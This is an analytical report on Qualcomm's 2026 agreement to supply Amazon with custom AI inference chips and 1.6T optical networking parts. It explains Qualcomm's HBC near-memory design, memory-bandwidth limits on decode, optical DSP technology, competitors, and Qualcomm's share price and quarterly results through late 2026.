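Qualcomm sells both services. At the June investor day, Tony Pialis, who runs its data-center division, said the company takes customers' specifications and helps them build their chips (Qualcomm). It may write some of the logic, or split a customer's design into chiplets, which are small chips that work together in one package. Pialis said Qualcomm can also add technology such as its own computing units, HBC and Alphawave's data links. One product could combine an Amazon chiplet for arithmetic with a Qualcomm chiplet that moves data in and out. Chief executive Cristiano Amon said many of the custom projects contained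 Alphawave's circuits, so Amazon's chip may well include some Qualcomm technology even if the architecture is Amazon's.

Palkhiwala's remarks in September fit an Amazon design better. The word "manufacturing" may be the reporter's, but Palkhiwala stressed Qualcomm's experience with advanced chips and "high-yield manufacturing", meaning that a large share of the chips on each wafer work. Amon said in June that Qualcomm uses more than a million advanced wafers a year and takes more than 75 designs to tape-out. This experience would help Amazon even if it already had a finished design.

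The low margin that Palkhiwala forecast in July is weak evidence for the same conclusion, because a company usually earns less from producing someone else's design than from selling its own. But he said on the same call that wafers, packaging, testing and memory were all becoming more expensive, which would also reduce the margin on a Qualcomm design.

There is less direct evidence for a Qualcomm architecture. In the September announcement, Amon said Qualcomm was bringing its leadership in "advanced processing and power-efficient compute" (Qualcomm), but that description would fit almost any chip. A better argument is that Amazon already had partners for layout and production, whereas HBC would give it something new. But advanced wafers were scarce in 2026, so Amazon also had a reason to want another manufacturing partner.

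### What the production dates rule out

The first chips are very unlikely to contain HBC. Qualcomm had only just taped out its first HBC chip in late July and planned to launch the first HBC product, the AI250 accelerator, in mid-2027. It expected revenue from Amazon at least six months earlier.

An early start to production would not by itself rule out HBC. Amon told investors in June that Qualcomm sometimes begins mass production as soon as the foundry has finished the masks, before any samples come back. In principle, Qualcomm could have done this with HBC and had wafers in production by September. But that would be a reckless way to make the first generation of a new kind of chip, and LSEG's transcript of the July call shows that potential customers were still waiting to see HBC work.

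The dates still allow for a Qualcomm architecture without HBC. The AI200, due in 2026, uses ordinary phone memory. Qualcomm could have adapted its computing units for Amazon, but the schedule would have been tight. If Amazon's chip is the one that Qualcomm (2026) described as "on track" in its April results, Amazon or Alphawave had probably already done much of the design.

Later generations could use HBC. Amazon would probably want to test the AI250 in 2027 before ordering a custom version, which would need its own design work and tape-out. On that schedule, a custom HBC chip could realistically arrive in 2028 or 2029. The warrant runs until 2036, which leaves time for several generations, but Amazon has not publicly committed to using HBC in any of them.

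### Why memory limits decode

HBC is meant to speed up decode, in which the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token. With a 70-gigabyte model and memory that delivers 8 terabytes per second, about the speed of the memory on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the limit for one user is:

8,000 gigabytes per second ÷ 70 gigabytes per token ≈ 114 tokens per second

With a single user, the chip uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations for every byte it reads. Amazon's Trainium3 can perform about 514 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it would use only about 0.4 percent of its arithmetic capacity.

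Chip designers describe this with the roofline model, which Qualcomm's *HBC vs HBM vs SRAM* (2026) uses to make the case for HBC:

Attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

During prefill, the chip applies each weight to all the tokens in the prompt, so it does many operations per byte and can approach its peak speed. During decode with few users, it does only one or two operations per byte, by Qualcomm's estimate, and memory bandwidth limits its speed.

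Operators get more operations per byte by batching, which means serving many users each time the chip reads the weights. But the chip also has to read each user's context, the stored results of its work on that user's text. The table below uses the same model and memory speed and assumes each user's context takes up 2 gigabytes, which is plausible for a conversation of about ten thousand tokens.

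| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 GB | 111 | 111 |
| 10 | 90 GB | 89 | 889 |
| 100 | 270 GB | 30 | 2,963 |

With 100 users, the chip produces about 27 times as many tokens as it does with one, which makes each token far cheaper. But each user's answer arrives at about a quarter of the speed. Serving 100 users also uses nearly all of a Blackwell Ultra's 288 gigabytes of memory.

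Batching helps much less when contexts are long. An AI agent working through a large collection of documents might need 20 gigabytes of context. With ten such users, the chip would have to read 270 gigabytes per step, as much as with the 100 users in the table, but would produce only 296 tokens per second in total. Beyond that point, faster memory would help more than a larger batch.

### How HBC works

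In most large AI chips, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor on a silicon interposer with thousands of fine wires. During decode, all the weights must cross the interposer for every token. The newest HBM has 2,048 data connections per stack and delivers about 2 terabytes per second, according to the first part of Qualcomm's *HBC vs HBM vs SRAM* (2026). Moving this much data uses a lot of electricity, and the packaging is expensive and in short supply.

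HBC takes the AI accelerator out of the main chip and places it beneath a stack of LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm reveals HBC near-memory AI architecture, AI250 and AI350 accelerators*. Vertical wires through the silicon connect the layers. They are much shorter than the wires across an interposer, and the design has room for many more of them, so the accelerator can read data faster and use less energy per bit.

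The operator first loads the model's weights into the memory stacks. To generate a token, the main processor sends the input for one layer of the model, a list of several thousand numbers, to the accelerator under the memory. The accelerator reads the weights above it, multiplies them by the input and adds up the products. It sends the result back to the main processor, which does the more complicated work and prepares the input for the next layer. Qualcomm's *The next frontier in AI inference infrastructure* (2026) describes this division of work and says the accelerator could be anything from a simple fixed-purpose circuit to a full processor.

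For example, a layer might contain a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, which takes up 67 megabytes at one byte per weight. An HBM system has to send all 67 megabytes to the processor. In an HBC system, only the input and the result travel between the two chips. Together they take up about 33 kilobytes at two bytes per number, or about 1/2,000 as much.

The saving is smaller with a large batch. An HBM system sends the weights only once for 100 users, but an HBC system sends 100 inputs and 100 results, or 3.3 megabytes, which is one-twentieth as much data as the HBM system moves. The layers of a large model also have to be spread over several stacks, and combining the partial results adds traffic. Qualcomm claims only that HBC does "several times more useful work" for each byte that leaves the memory.

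The advantage should shrink less in attention, the part of the model that searches the stored context for relevant information. Each user has a separate context, so a larger batch does not reduce how much context an HBM system must move per user. The accelerator in an HBC system can search the context where it is stored and send back a short result. Qualcomm expects HBC's largest advantage to come from attention and to grow as contexts get longer.

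Qualcomm also acknowledges that HBC is not the best choice for every job. Some chips keep the model's weights in SRAM, a very fast memory on the same silicon as the computing units. With few users, these chips can match or beat HBC at the parts of the model that use only fixed weights. Cerebras's machine, which Amazon planned to use for decode in Bedrock, relies on SRAM. SRAM's main weakness is capacity, because it takes up a lot of silicon. A large model may therefore need many devices and a fast network between them.

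HBC also has to compete with new versions of HBM. Memory makers have started to build the bottom layer of each stack with advanced logic circuits and to customize it for individual buyers. Qualcomm argues that this only makes data transfer more efficient, because the processor still has to receive all the data. That is fair if the layer only manages data, but a memory maker could also put computing units there, which would greatly reduce Qualcomm's advantage.

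### Packaging, heat and yield

HBC needs no interposer and sits on an organic substrate, the usual base for a packaged chip, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Qualcomm pushes compute next to memory*. This makes its packaging cheaper in one respect and could let Qualcomm avoid one of the industry's worst shortages, which would make HBC attractive to Amazon even if it were no faster than HBM.

The stacking is difficult. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) calls Qualcomm's reasoning sound but lists yield, heat, programmability and immature software as the main risks. Heat is a problem because the accelerator sits under memory cells that lose their data faster as they get hotter. The system must then either refresh them more often, which takes time and power, or run the accelerator more slowly.

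The yield problem comes from joining whole wafers before cutting them into chips, the method Counterpoint Research describes. This method allows very dense connections, but the manufacturer can't set aside faulty chips before stacking. If 95 percent of the chips on each of five wafers work, only about 77 percent of the five-layer stacks will have no faulty layer. Memory makers can repair some faults with spare circuits, so the actual loss may be smaller.

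### What Qualcomm claims for HBC

Qualcomm has published several performance figures for HBC. All of them are design targets or its own estimates.

| Claim | Applies to | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 133 terabytes per second per card, 18 times the effective memory bandwidth | AI250 | Qualcomm's AI200 |
| 54 times the effective memory bandwidth | AI300 | Qualcomm's AI200 |
| 6 times the bandwidth per watt | HBC cards | Published specifications of competing HBM products |
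| 200 times the memory capacity per watt | HBC racks | Published specifications of competing SRAM products |
| 4 to 8 times the performance per watt | AI300 | Existing GPU-based designs, on memory bandwidth per watt per card |

The 18-fold increase implies that the AI200 has a bandwidth of about 7.4 terabytes per second, slightly less than the GPU in the example above. At 133 terabytes per second, an AI250 card could read a 70-gigabyte model 1,900 times per second. But this "effective" bandwidth is the bandwidth inside the memory stacks, which helps only with work that the accelerators there can do. If reading memory takes 90 percent of the time needed for each token, and HBC makes that part 17 times as fast while leaving the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes about 6.5 times as fast.

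Futurum reports the claimed advantage as 4 to 8 times better decode performance per watt than HBM-based designs. Pialis described it to investors as up to eight times as many tokens per watt as traditional GPUs. But the press release from the same day bases the figure on memory bandwidth per watt (Qualcomm). Bandwidth is usually the main limit on decode speed, so it is a reasonable guide, but a chip with eight times the bandwidth per watt won't necessarily produce eight times as many tokens per watt.

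The claim also compares a future product with current ones. It applies to the AI300, which uses second-generation HBC and won't be available for customers to test until 2028. Qualcomm does not name the GPUs it used for comparison, and their successors will have faster memory. Amazon's own Trainium4, expected in late 2027, may have about four times the memory bandwidth of Trainium3.

In the article on HBC and its rivals, Qualcomm's engineering executive Rashid Attar advises buyers to ask for throughput on realistic workloads and batch sizes (Qualcomm). The company's published figures for HBC don't meet that standard yet, and by early December 2026 it did not appear to have published any measurements from a working HBC chip. Its engineers may have had samples by then, since the tape-out was more than four months earlier.

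### Qualcomm's margins and Amazon's dependence

If Qualcomm is manufacturing an Amazon design, its revenue could be large but its margin low, because much of what Amazon pays would cover wafers, packaging and perhaps memory. For example, if Qualcomm bought $300 of memory for each chip and resold it at cost, its revenue would rise by $300 per chip but its profit would not. Amazon could also compare Qualcomm's price with what Alchip or Marvell would charge for similar work.

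A chip based on HBC should be more profitable, because Amazon could not get the same technology elsewhere. Qualcomm's July forecast implied a gross margin of roughly 35 percent on data-center sales, while its chip division usually earns about 49 percent. Over $60 billion of sales, the higher margin would add $8.4 billion of gross profit. Qualcomm has not said what margin it expects on HBC, and it would have to pay for developing the technology out of that profit.

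Amazon would be taking a greater risk with HBC. If it owns the chip's architecture and logic, it can give the next generation to another partner without starting again and keep most of its software, as it did when it moved its Trainium work from Marvell to Alchip. The new partner would still have to repeat the physical layout and replace any blocks licensed from Qualcomm.

With HBC, Amazon would have to write software for accelerators that only Qualcomm supplies. It would also have less choice in buying memory. Several companies make HBM to a common standard, so Amazon can change suppliers between generations or use two at once. HBC bonds the memory and the accelerator together, so Amazon could not replace one without the other. A delay at Qualcomm or a fault in its stacking process could hold up the whole product.

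Qualcomm also plans to sell HBC accelerators to other companies, including Amazon's competitors. Futurum points out that Broadcom and Marvell have deliberately avoided competing with their custom-chip customers in this way. Amazon might hesitate to show its designs to a supplier that sells rival accelerators, and HBC would give it no lasting advantage if Microsoft could buy the same technology.

Amazon could limit its dependence on Qualcomm by having Annapurna design the main processor and buying only the HBC stacks from Qualcomm. The main processor and the accelerator under the memory are separate pieces of silicon, and Qualcomm plans to offer HBC as an optional addition to its own server CPU. Amazon would then keep control of most of the architecture, though it would still need new software and another source of fast memory if it later left Qualcomm.

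## The optical networking part of the agreement

The September press release gives more detail about the optical links, which carry data between machines as light, than about the custom chips. It lists a speed of 1.6 terabits per second (1.6T) and two technologies, SerDes and optical DSPs. Qualcomm strengthened both technologies by buying Alphawave.

### Why AI data centers need fiber

A large AI model doesn't fit on one chip, so operators spread it over many. The chips have to exchange partial results at each layer of the model, and a slow link delays them all. Using different machines for prefill and decode adds traffic, because the stored context has to move between them. An AI agent's context of 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits, would take 0.4 seconds to cross a link of 400 gigabits per second, and 0.1 seconds at 1.6 terabits per second (1.6T).

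CircleID's *Amazon Taps Qualcomm for AI Chips and Optical Data Center Networking* attributes the optical part of the agreement to the growing need for fast links among processors, memory and racks. In Qualcomm's *Investor Day 2026 Transcript* (2026), Tony Pialis, the head of its data-center division, called connectivity the industry's third bottleneck, after memory and software. He said demand for it doubles every two years along with AI computing power.

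Copper cables are cheap and use little or no power, so operators prefer them for short distances. But copper loses more of a signal as the frequency rises, because the current flows closer to the wire's surface and the insulation absorbs more energy. At 200 gigabits per second on one pair of wires, an ordinary cable loses most of the signal's power within a meter or two, and doubling the speed roughly halves the usable length.

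Active electrical cables like Credo's, with signal-boosting chips at each end, can reach a neighboring rack. Links longer than a few meters use fiber. Light loses less than a tenth of its power per kilometer of fiber, and that loss hardly depends on how much data the light carries. Each time speeds increase, some copper links have to be replaced with optical ones.

### From one chip to another

Suppose an AI chip sends one bit to a chip in another rack. Inside the first chip, the bit travels on one of many parallel wires, perhaps 200, each carrying one gigabit (a billion bits) per second. A chip package has no room for hundreds of outside connections per link, so the SerDes merges the parallel streams into one stream of 200 gigabits per second. This stream crosses a short stretch of circuit board to an optical module, a metal plug-in unit about the size of a finger.

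In the module, the optical DSP removes the distortion the signal picked up on the circuit board. A driver circuit amplifies the cleaned signal and feeds it to a modulator, which varies the brightness of a steady laser beam. The fiber carries the light to a second module, where a photodiode turns it back into a weak electrical current. An amplifier and another DSP restore the signal, and the SerDes on the receiving chip then spreads the bits over parallel wires again.

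The laser and the modulator turn electrical signals into light. The DSP, which Deutscher describes as doing this, handles only electrical signals. It contains its own SerDes circuits because data enters and leaves it in fast serial streams.

Two distant chips rarely share a direct fiber. Data between them usually passes through several switches, and at each switch one module converts the light into electricity and another converts it back. A single message can go through six or eight modules, each of which costs money and uses power.

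### How eight lanes make 1.6T

A 1.6T module usually has eight lanes in each direction:

8 lanes × 200 gigabits per second = 1,600 gigabits per second = 1.6 terabits per second

The lanes can use separate fibers or share a fiber by using different colors of light.

The simplest way to send bits as light is to use two levels of brightness, one for 0 and one for 1. Each lane of a 1.6T link instead uses four levels, a method called PAM4. The four levels represent 00, 01, 11 and 10, so each pulse, or symbol, carries two bits. A lane therefore needs only 100 billion symbols per second to carry 200 gigabits per second. Each symbol lasts ten trillionths of a second.

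Four levels are harder to tell apart than two. Over the same brightness range, neighboring levels are only a third as far apart, so it takes much less noise to cause an error.

### What the DSP corrects

A signal that travels through wires, a modulator and fiber becomes smeared, and part of each symbol runs into the next. Suppose the four levels are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a fifth of each symbol's strength spills over. If a 3 comes before a 1, the second symbol arrives as:

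1 + (0.2 × 3) = 1.6

The nearest level is 2, so a simple receiver would misread the symbol as 2. A DSP that has already decoded the previous symbol as 3 can subtract 0.6 and recover the 1. In real links the smearing extends over many symbols, and the DSP keeps adjusting its corrections as temperatures and components change. It also works out the timing of the symbols and compensates for levels that the modulator spaces unevenly.

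Some errors get through anyway. If one bit in 10,000 is wrong, a 1.6T link produces 160 million errors per second. Forward error correction adds check data that lets the receiver repair these errors without the data being sent again. A common Ethernet code divides the data into blocks of 514 ten-bit units and adds 30 check units to each block, which lets the receiver repair up to 15 wrong units per block. The chips at the two ends of the link often run this code, and the DSPs may add another.

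The check data takes up capacity, so with this code a lane has to run at about 212 gigabits per second to deliver 200. Chip companies therefore sell SerDes for these lanes as "224G", which leaves some room for overhead.

### The power a module draws

When Nvidia introduced switches with built-in optics in March 2025, it said an ordinary 1.6T module draws 30 watts. Modules with newer DSPs can draw less, often between 20 and 25 watts. The DSP typically uses about half of the power, and the laser, driver and amplifiers use most of the rest.

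A data center with 100,000 such links needs 200,000 modules. At 30 watts each, they draw 6 megawatts, of which the DSPs use about 3. DSPs that needed a fifth less power would save about 0.6 megawatts, which the operator could use for AI chips. Qualcomm is known for power-efficient phone chips, but its June presentation gives no power figures for its optical DSPs, so it is unclear whether they use less power than competitors' DSPs.

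### What Qualcomm gained from Alphawave

When Qualcomm announced the purchase of Alphawave, it said the company sold licensable circuit designs, custom chips, finished connectivity products and chiplets. Together, these provide connections over almost every distance in a data center. The table is based on Qualcomm's *Investor Day 2026* (2026), the slides that Pialis presented in June.

| Distance | Technology | Where it goes |
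|---|---|---|
| Millimeters | Die-to-die links | Between chiplets in one package |
| Very short | Co-packaged optics | Beside a processor or switch chip |
| Meters | PAM4 over copper | Active electrical cables within and between racks |
| Up to 2 kilometers | PAM4 over fiber | Optical modules, and cables with the optics built in |
| Up to 20 kilometers | Coherent-lite | Optical modules for longer links |

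Coherent-lite encodes data in both the strength of the light wave and its phase, which is the position of its peaks and troughs. Qualcomm's version uses 16 combinations of phase and strength, so each symbol carries four bits instead of PAM4's two. The receiver is more complicated because it has to compare the incoming light with its own laser. Pialis said coherent-lite currently links buildings on a campus, but he expects it to move inside the data center "when PAM4 runs out of steam." The CO400, which Deutscher calls Qualcomm's most advanced optical DSP, has a range of about 12 miles, close to the 20 kilometers on the slide.

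Qualcomm's first-generation DSPs, for 800-gigabit-per-second (800G) links, were already in production in June. Pialis expected the second generation, with 224G SerDes, to enter production by the end of 2026. The slides show 1.6T modules and cables in 2026 and 2027, and 3.2T versions with 448G SerDes in 2028. An eight-lane 3.2T link would need 400 gigabits per second from each lane, so the SerDes must first double in speed.

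Alphawave's technology had been slow to reach customers. Pialis told investors he had been talking for two years about getting the connectivity products into production.

### What Qualcomm will sell to Amazon

The press release commits the two companies to very little. Qualcomm writes that they are "working on" optical solutions "extending up to 1.6T" and on later generations, for use within Amazon's data-center networks. "Up to 1.6T" also covers slower links. If Amazon bought optical parts from Qualcomm in the last months of 2026, at least some were probably for 800G, because Qualcomm was just starting to produce 1.6T parts.

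Neither company has explained whether Amazon will buy chips, complete modules or licensed designs. Chips are the most likely, because the investor-day slides describe Qualcomm's connectivity products as optical and electrical DSPs, which customers use in modules and cables. The press release also mentions DSP and SerDes technologies but not modules. Futurum refers to "module-class optical connectivity", which could mean either a module or the chip inside it.

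If Qualcomm sells DSPs, a module maker such as Fabrinet will normally buy them, build them into modules and sell the modules to Amazon. Qualcomm's direct customer would then be the module maker, even though Amazon had chosen the chip. Such indirect purchases count under Credo's warrant, but it is unclear from the published descriptions of Qualcomm's warrant whether they count there too. Some of the optical business might therefore not count toward the $60 billion.

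The choice also affects how much Qualcomm can earn. A complete module sells for far more than its DSP, but the seller has to pay for the laser, the other components and the assembly. A license brings in less revenue than either, with almost no manufacturing cost. At an assumed price of $150 per DSP, Qualcomm would need to sell about 6.7 million for $1 billion in revenue. Optical chips could be a good business for Qualcomm, but they are unlikely to account for more than a small part of $60 billion.

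SerDes circuits may also bring in money through Amazon's custom inference chip from Qualcomm, which needs them too. If that chip contains Alphawave's SerDes, Amazon will pay for them as part of the chip, whatever it buys for its optical links.

### Marvell, Broadcom and the other suppliers

Qualcomm is entering a market with strong incumbents. Futurum writes that Marvell's optical DSPs dominate the modules hyperscalers buy, and that Broadcom supplies switch chips and DSPs for most AI networks. Marvell announced its first 1.6T optical DSP in March 2023, more than three years before Qualcomm expected to have one in production. Marvell's five-year agreement with AWS also covers optical DSPs. Smaller competitors include MaxLinear and Credo, which makes optical DSPs as well as cables.

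Standards make this market easier for a newcomer to enter than the market for AI chips. Modules that follow the same Ethernet standard can generally work together, so Amazon could have a Qualcomm DSP at one end of a fiber and a Marvell DSP at the other, and its programmers wouldn't have to rewrite any AI software. Amazon would still need to test the modules thoroughly, since a link that fails now and then can interrupt a job running on thousands of chips. Once it has approved several suppliers, it can divide its orders among them and change the shares later.

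This helps Qualcomm win its first orders but also makes those orders harder to keep. Amazon could use Qualcomm mainly to get a better price from Marvell. Futurum leaves open whether Qualcomm will be a main supplier or a second source, and expects the module supply chain to show which before Qualcomm's own reports do.

The warrant gives Amazon some reason to prefer Qualcomm, but Amazon also has warrants from Marvell and Astera Labs, so it may earn the right to buy shares in whichever of the three it chooses.

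Futurum sees Qualcomm's main advantage as having SerDes, optical DSPs and custom computing chips in one engineering organization. Engineers who design both ends of the electrical connection between a chip and a module can tune them to each other and may find faults sooner. But Broadcom and Marvell also combine custom chips with networking products, so Qualcomm would have to do this better.

### Designs without a separate DSP

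A larger long-term risk for Qualcomm's DSP business is that customers may no longer need a DSP in every module. Linear pluggable optics leave it out. The SerDes in the switch or AI chip sends its signal straight to the driver and modulator, and the SerDes at the other end has to correct all the distortion. If the DSP uses half of a module's power, removing it could save up to 15 of 30 watts, minus any extra power the SerDes needs. The signal also arrives slightly sooner.

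The drawback is that without a DSP to clean up the signal halfway, the chip, circuit board and module all have to match closely, which makes it harder to combine parts from different suppliers. There is much less room for error at 200 gigabits per lane than at 100. A compromise design keeps the DSP for one direction, usually sending, and removes it for the other.

Co-packaged optics go further by putting the modulator and photodiode in the same package as the switch or processor. The electrical signal then travels millimeters or a few centimeters instead of crossing a circuit board, and picks up so little distortion that it doesn't need a separate DSP. Nvidia said its version uses 9 watts for a 1.6T connection, compared with 30 for a module. For the 200,000 connections in the earlier example, that would reduce the total from 6 megawatts to 1.8.

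The main problem with co-packaged optics is repair. A technician can replace a faulty module in a minute, but a fault inside the package may mean replacing an expensive switch. Lasers fail more often than the other parts, so manufacturers often keep them outside the package. Buyers also can't choose their modules separately, which matters to a company like Amazon that wants several suppliers.

Qualcomm has products for both possibilities. Its slides include co-packaged optics, and Pialis said his team had worked for more than five years on silicon photonics, which means building optical parts on silicon chips. Linear optics need a very good SerDes, which Qualcomm can sell or license. It would lose DSP sales but could make up for some of them elsewhere. Marvell has prepared for the same change by buying Celestial AI. The September agreement mentions optical DSPs, so at least the first products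 for Amazon will probably use conventional modules.

### Amazon's network

In June 2026 Amazon agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of equipment from Corning, a leading maker of optical cable, according to Deutscher. Futurum links the Qualcomm agreement to two Amazon projects, a 20-million-kilometer fiber backbone and a new way of wiring the switches inside data centers.

The backbone, which links data centers across and between continents, is probably not very relevant. The longest-range technology on Qualcomm's slides reaches 20 kilometers. Coherent-lite modules could connect neighboring buildings, but long-distance routes need more powerful optics. According to the press release, the collaboration also covers only links within Amazon's data-center networks.

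The new wiring design, which Amazon calls RNG, is a better fit. It connects switches to each other in a partly random pattern, while most large data centers arrange them in layers, like a tree. In a layered network, a message between distant racks goes up through the layers and down again. With three layers, it may cross four links between switches and pass through eight optical modules.

Random connections can produce short routes. A switch with direct links to 32 others can reach up to 992 more over two links and about 30,000 more over three. A three-link route uses six modules instead of eight, and the network doesn't need upper layers of switches that only pass on traffic. Futurum reports that AWS claims RNG reduces the power used by the network inside a building by about 40 percent.

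RNG could raise or lower Qualcomm's sales. Its random pattern links switches in different parts of a building, and those links are too long for copper, so it favors fiber. But a design that needs fewer switches and shorter routes may need fewer optical modules for the same amount of traffic. Amazon is building so much capacity that its total purchases of optical parts will probably still rise.

The links between AI chips in the same system are a separate opportunity for Qualcomm. Its slides list controllers for UALink among its connectivity technologies, and one version of Trainium4 will use that standard. Neither company has said that Amazon will use Qualcomm's controllers.

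### The unnamed optical customer of November 2026

On 4 November Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, told analysts that the company had recently made a deal with a global hyperscaler for optical connectivity chips. *The chips are down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Amon did not name the customer.

The unnamed hyperscaler is probably a second customer, not Amazon. Qualcomm had publicly named Amazon as an optical customer two months earlier, so it had no obvious reason to hide the name in November. Baburajan K (2026), in *Qualcomm FY2026 Revenue Falls 2% to $43.24 Billion*, also counts two connectivity customers, "including Amazon".

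The count doesn't prove this, because Pialis had already said in June that an unnamed hyperscaler had approved Qualcomm's connectivity products. If that hyperscaler was Amazon, the November customer must be a different company. If it was another company, that company and Amazon already make two, and the November deal would have to be a further agreement with one of them. It could be an extension of Amazon's agreement, though it would be odd for Amon to be secretive about a customer he had already announced.

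The first explanation would also mean that Amazon had approved Alphawave's products by June, before it signed the wider agreement. If the November customer is another company, its orders will add to Qualcomm's data-center revenue but will not bring Amazon closer to the $60 billion ceiling.

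## Qualcomm's results and the analysts' dispute, September to December 2026

Qualcomm's shares rose as much as almost 9 percent on 8 September, the day of the announcement, but closed only 3.2 percent higher. Qualcomm later reported a weak quarter but forecast more data-center revenue than analysts had expected. By early December, its shares had fallen below their pre-deal price.

### The share price on 8 September

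Press reports of the share price reaction differ because reporters wrote at different times of day. The shares opened more than 6 percent higher, according to 钛媒体's *美股开盘*, a Chinese market bulletin. Reuters, in a story carried by KSL, reported a rise of more than 7 percent in early trading. Edgeman (2026), in *Qualcomm (NASDAQ:QCOM) Shares Up 3.2%*, gives the day's high as $183.49 and the last price as $174.09, up from a previous close of about $168.70.

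The wider market explains little of Qualcomm's fall from its high. The S&P 500 index of large US companies was down 0.1 percent at the open and 0.6 percent at the close, according to 凤凰网's *美股三大指数收跌，光通信逆市走强* (2026). Chip companies did better than most, with AMD up 5.9 percent and the Philadelphia semiconductor index up 1.3 percent, so Qualcomm beat its industry by only about 2 percentage points.

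The 3.2 percent rise added $5.8 billion to Qualcomm's market value, based on about 1,070 million shares. About $3.4 billion of that was beyond the industry's general gain. That is modest for an agreement that could bring in $60 billion of sales. At a gross margin of 35 percent, roughly what Qualcomm's July forecast implied for data-center products, those sales would produce $21 billion of gross profit over ten years. Investors probably expected Amazon to buy much less than $60 billion, or had already counted on some of its orders. Qualcomm had told them in July about two unnamed hyperscalers, and Duprey (2026), in *Amazon Just Handed Qualcomm a Slice of AWS's AI Buildout*, treated the announcement as simply naming the customer Qualcomm had first mentioned in April.

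Marvell's shares rose 0.8 percent that day and Broadcom's rose 3 percent. Both companies also sell chips to AWS, but their shareholders don't seem to have worried much that the companies would lose Amazon's business to Qualcomm.

Qualcomm's shares rose another 4.3 percent on 15 September, to a two-month high, as Scott (2026) reported in *Qualcomm (NASDAQ: QCOM) Hits Two-Month High*.

### The favorable case

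Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum, wrote on X that "this deal alone completely changed the calculus for Qualcomm" (Prior, 2026, *Qualcomm's (NASDAQ: QCOM) Amazon Web Services AI Chip Deal*). Futurum discloses that it has done paid work for companies it covers. It was already optimistic about Qualcomm before the deal, and had expected "a more durable, diversified growth profile" in fiscal 2026 (Futurum Group, *Qualcomm Q4 FY 2025*). Qualcomm's revenue then fell by 3 percent, although cars and connected devices grew from about 28 to 35 percent of chip sales.

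The best reason for optimism is that Amazon was a large, publicly named customer whose chips were already in production. Qualcomm had named Meta and Microsoft as customers in June, according to the Reuters story on KSL, but Meta's chips will not enter production until the second half of 2028, and Microsoft's chief executive had mentioned no order or date. Other hyperscalers may find it easier to order from Qualcomm once Amazon's engineers have tested its work. Prior reports that Qualcomm's finance chief, Akash Palkhiwala, told Bloomberg the agreement was "the first of many".

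Amazon can also easily afford the chips. Duprey writes that its capital spending was $53.1 billion in the June quarter, and that AWS had $496 billion in contracts it had signed but not yet fulfilled. The $60 billion ceiling is a little more than Amazon spends on data centers, warehouses and other equipment in three months. Spread over ten years, it would be less than 3 percent of Amazon's capital spending at that rate. Duprey's article appeared on 24/7 Wall St., which advertises its own list of stocks to buy on the same page, but the figures come from Amazon's results.

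Some commentators, including the analyst whom Fierce Network quoted, also saw the warrant as a sign of Amazon's intentions. The warrant is weak evidence of these, because Amazon paid nothing for it and loses nothing by ignoring it, as it has largely done with its second warrant from Plug Power. Amazon's initial purchase commitment and the chips in production are better evidence that it is serious.

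Newman's remark also goes too far. In November, two months after announcing the Amazon deal, Qualcomm repeated its June target of $5 billion in data-center revenue for fiscal 2027. If Amazon had brought much unexpected business for 2027, Qualcomm would have had good reason to expect more. Most likely, the June target already included Amazon, though a supply shortage could also have kept Qualcomm from raising it. In either case, the deal made the existing target more believable, which is useful but much less than a complete change.

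### Doubts about the orders

The main objection is that Amazon has not promised to buy anything close to $60 billion. Duprey also questioned whether Qualcomm, as a newcomer, could deliver in time.

Qualcomm's poor record in data centers is a stronger objection to the 2029 target than to the 2027 one, because the 2029 target depends on new CPUs and accelerators. The custom chips due in fiscal 2027 draw on Alphawave's experience and on Qualcomm's skill at managing large-scale production, which nobody seriously questions.

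The weakness of the 2027 target is that it depends on two hyperscalers. Prior (2026), in *Qualcomm (NASDAQ: QCOM) Faces Its First Real Data Center Test On February 2*, points out that a slowdown by either would seriously threaten the target. If each bought $2 billion of chips, for example, and one postponed half its order to the following year, Qualcomm would miss the target by 20 percent.

### The results of 4 November

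Qualcomm announced its results for the September quarter on 4 November. The figures in the table are from EconoTimes, except the chip total, which is the sum of the three lines above it.

| | September 2026 quarter | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Handset chips | $5.137 billion | −26% |
| Chips for cars | $1.990 billion | +89% |
| Chips for connected devices | $1.888 billion | +4% |
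| All three | $9.015 billion | −8% |
| Total revenue, official (GAAP) | $10.322 billion | −8% |
| Total revenue, adjusted | $10.442 billion | −7% |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $2.17 | −28% |

Phones accounted for most of the weakness in Qualcomm's results. Apple was using more of its own modems, and high memory prices were making phones more expensive. Worldwide phone shipments fell 20 percent to a 14-year low, according to *Qualcomm's (NASDAQ: QCOM) Chip Margins Crater* (Prior, 2026). Qualcomm's sales to carmakers almost doubled, but the increase offset only about half of the $1.8 billion decline in handset revenue.

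For the December quarter, Qualcomm forecast total revenue of $10.4 billion to $11.2 billion. The midpoint is about 12 percent below its revenue of $12.3 billion in the same quarter of 2025. It expected handset revenue to fall by another mid-single-digit percentage from the September quarter, or roughly $250 million, and data-center revenue to exceed $650 million. Analysts had expected $539 million, according to Prior, so Qualcomm's data-center forecast was about a fifth higher.

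Qualcomm's shares nevertheless fell more than 6 percent in after-hours trading, which Prior blames on the disappointing handset revenue and the lower profit margin. The shares fell even though SpaceX and Qualcomm announced the same day that SpaceX had chosen Qualcomm to supply radio equipment for a planned mobile network in the US.

Chief executive Cristiano Amon told analysts that Qualcomm's problem was supply. "If I had more supply, I would probably be doing better," he said, as Wheatley reports. This is hard to accept for phones, since handset makers were cutting production and selling from stock. It is more plausible for data centers, where buyers were competing for advanced wafers and memory. But Amon had said in June that Qualcomm had secured enough of both to meet its $5 billion data center target, so a shortage could limit sales above that target but would not be a good reason for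 missing it.

The press accounts of the November results give no figure for Amazon's orders. They report a deal for optical chips with another, unnamed hyperscaler, but no new purchase commitment from Amazon.

### The $650 million is a forecast

Qualcomm forecast data-center revenue of more than $650 million for the December quarter, as its own figures and both of Prior's later articles show. Wheatley, writing on the evening of the results, mistakenly reported that this revenue "rose to $650 million during the quarter" that had just ended.

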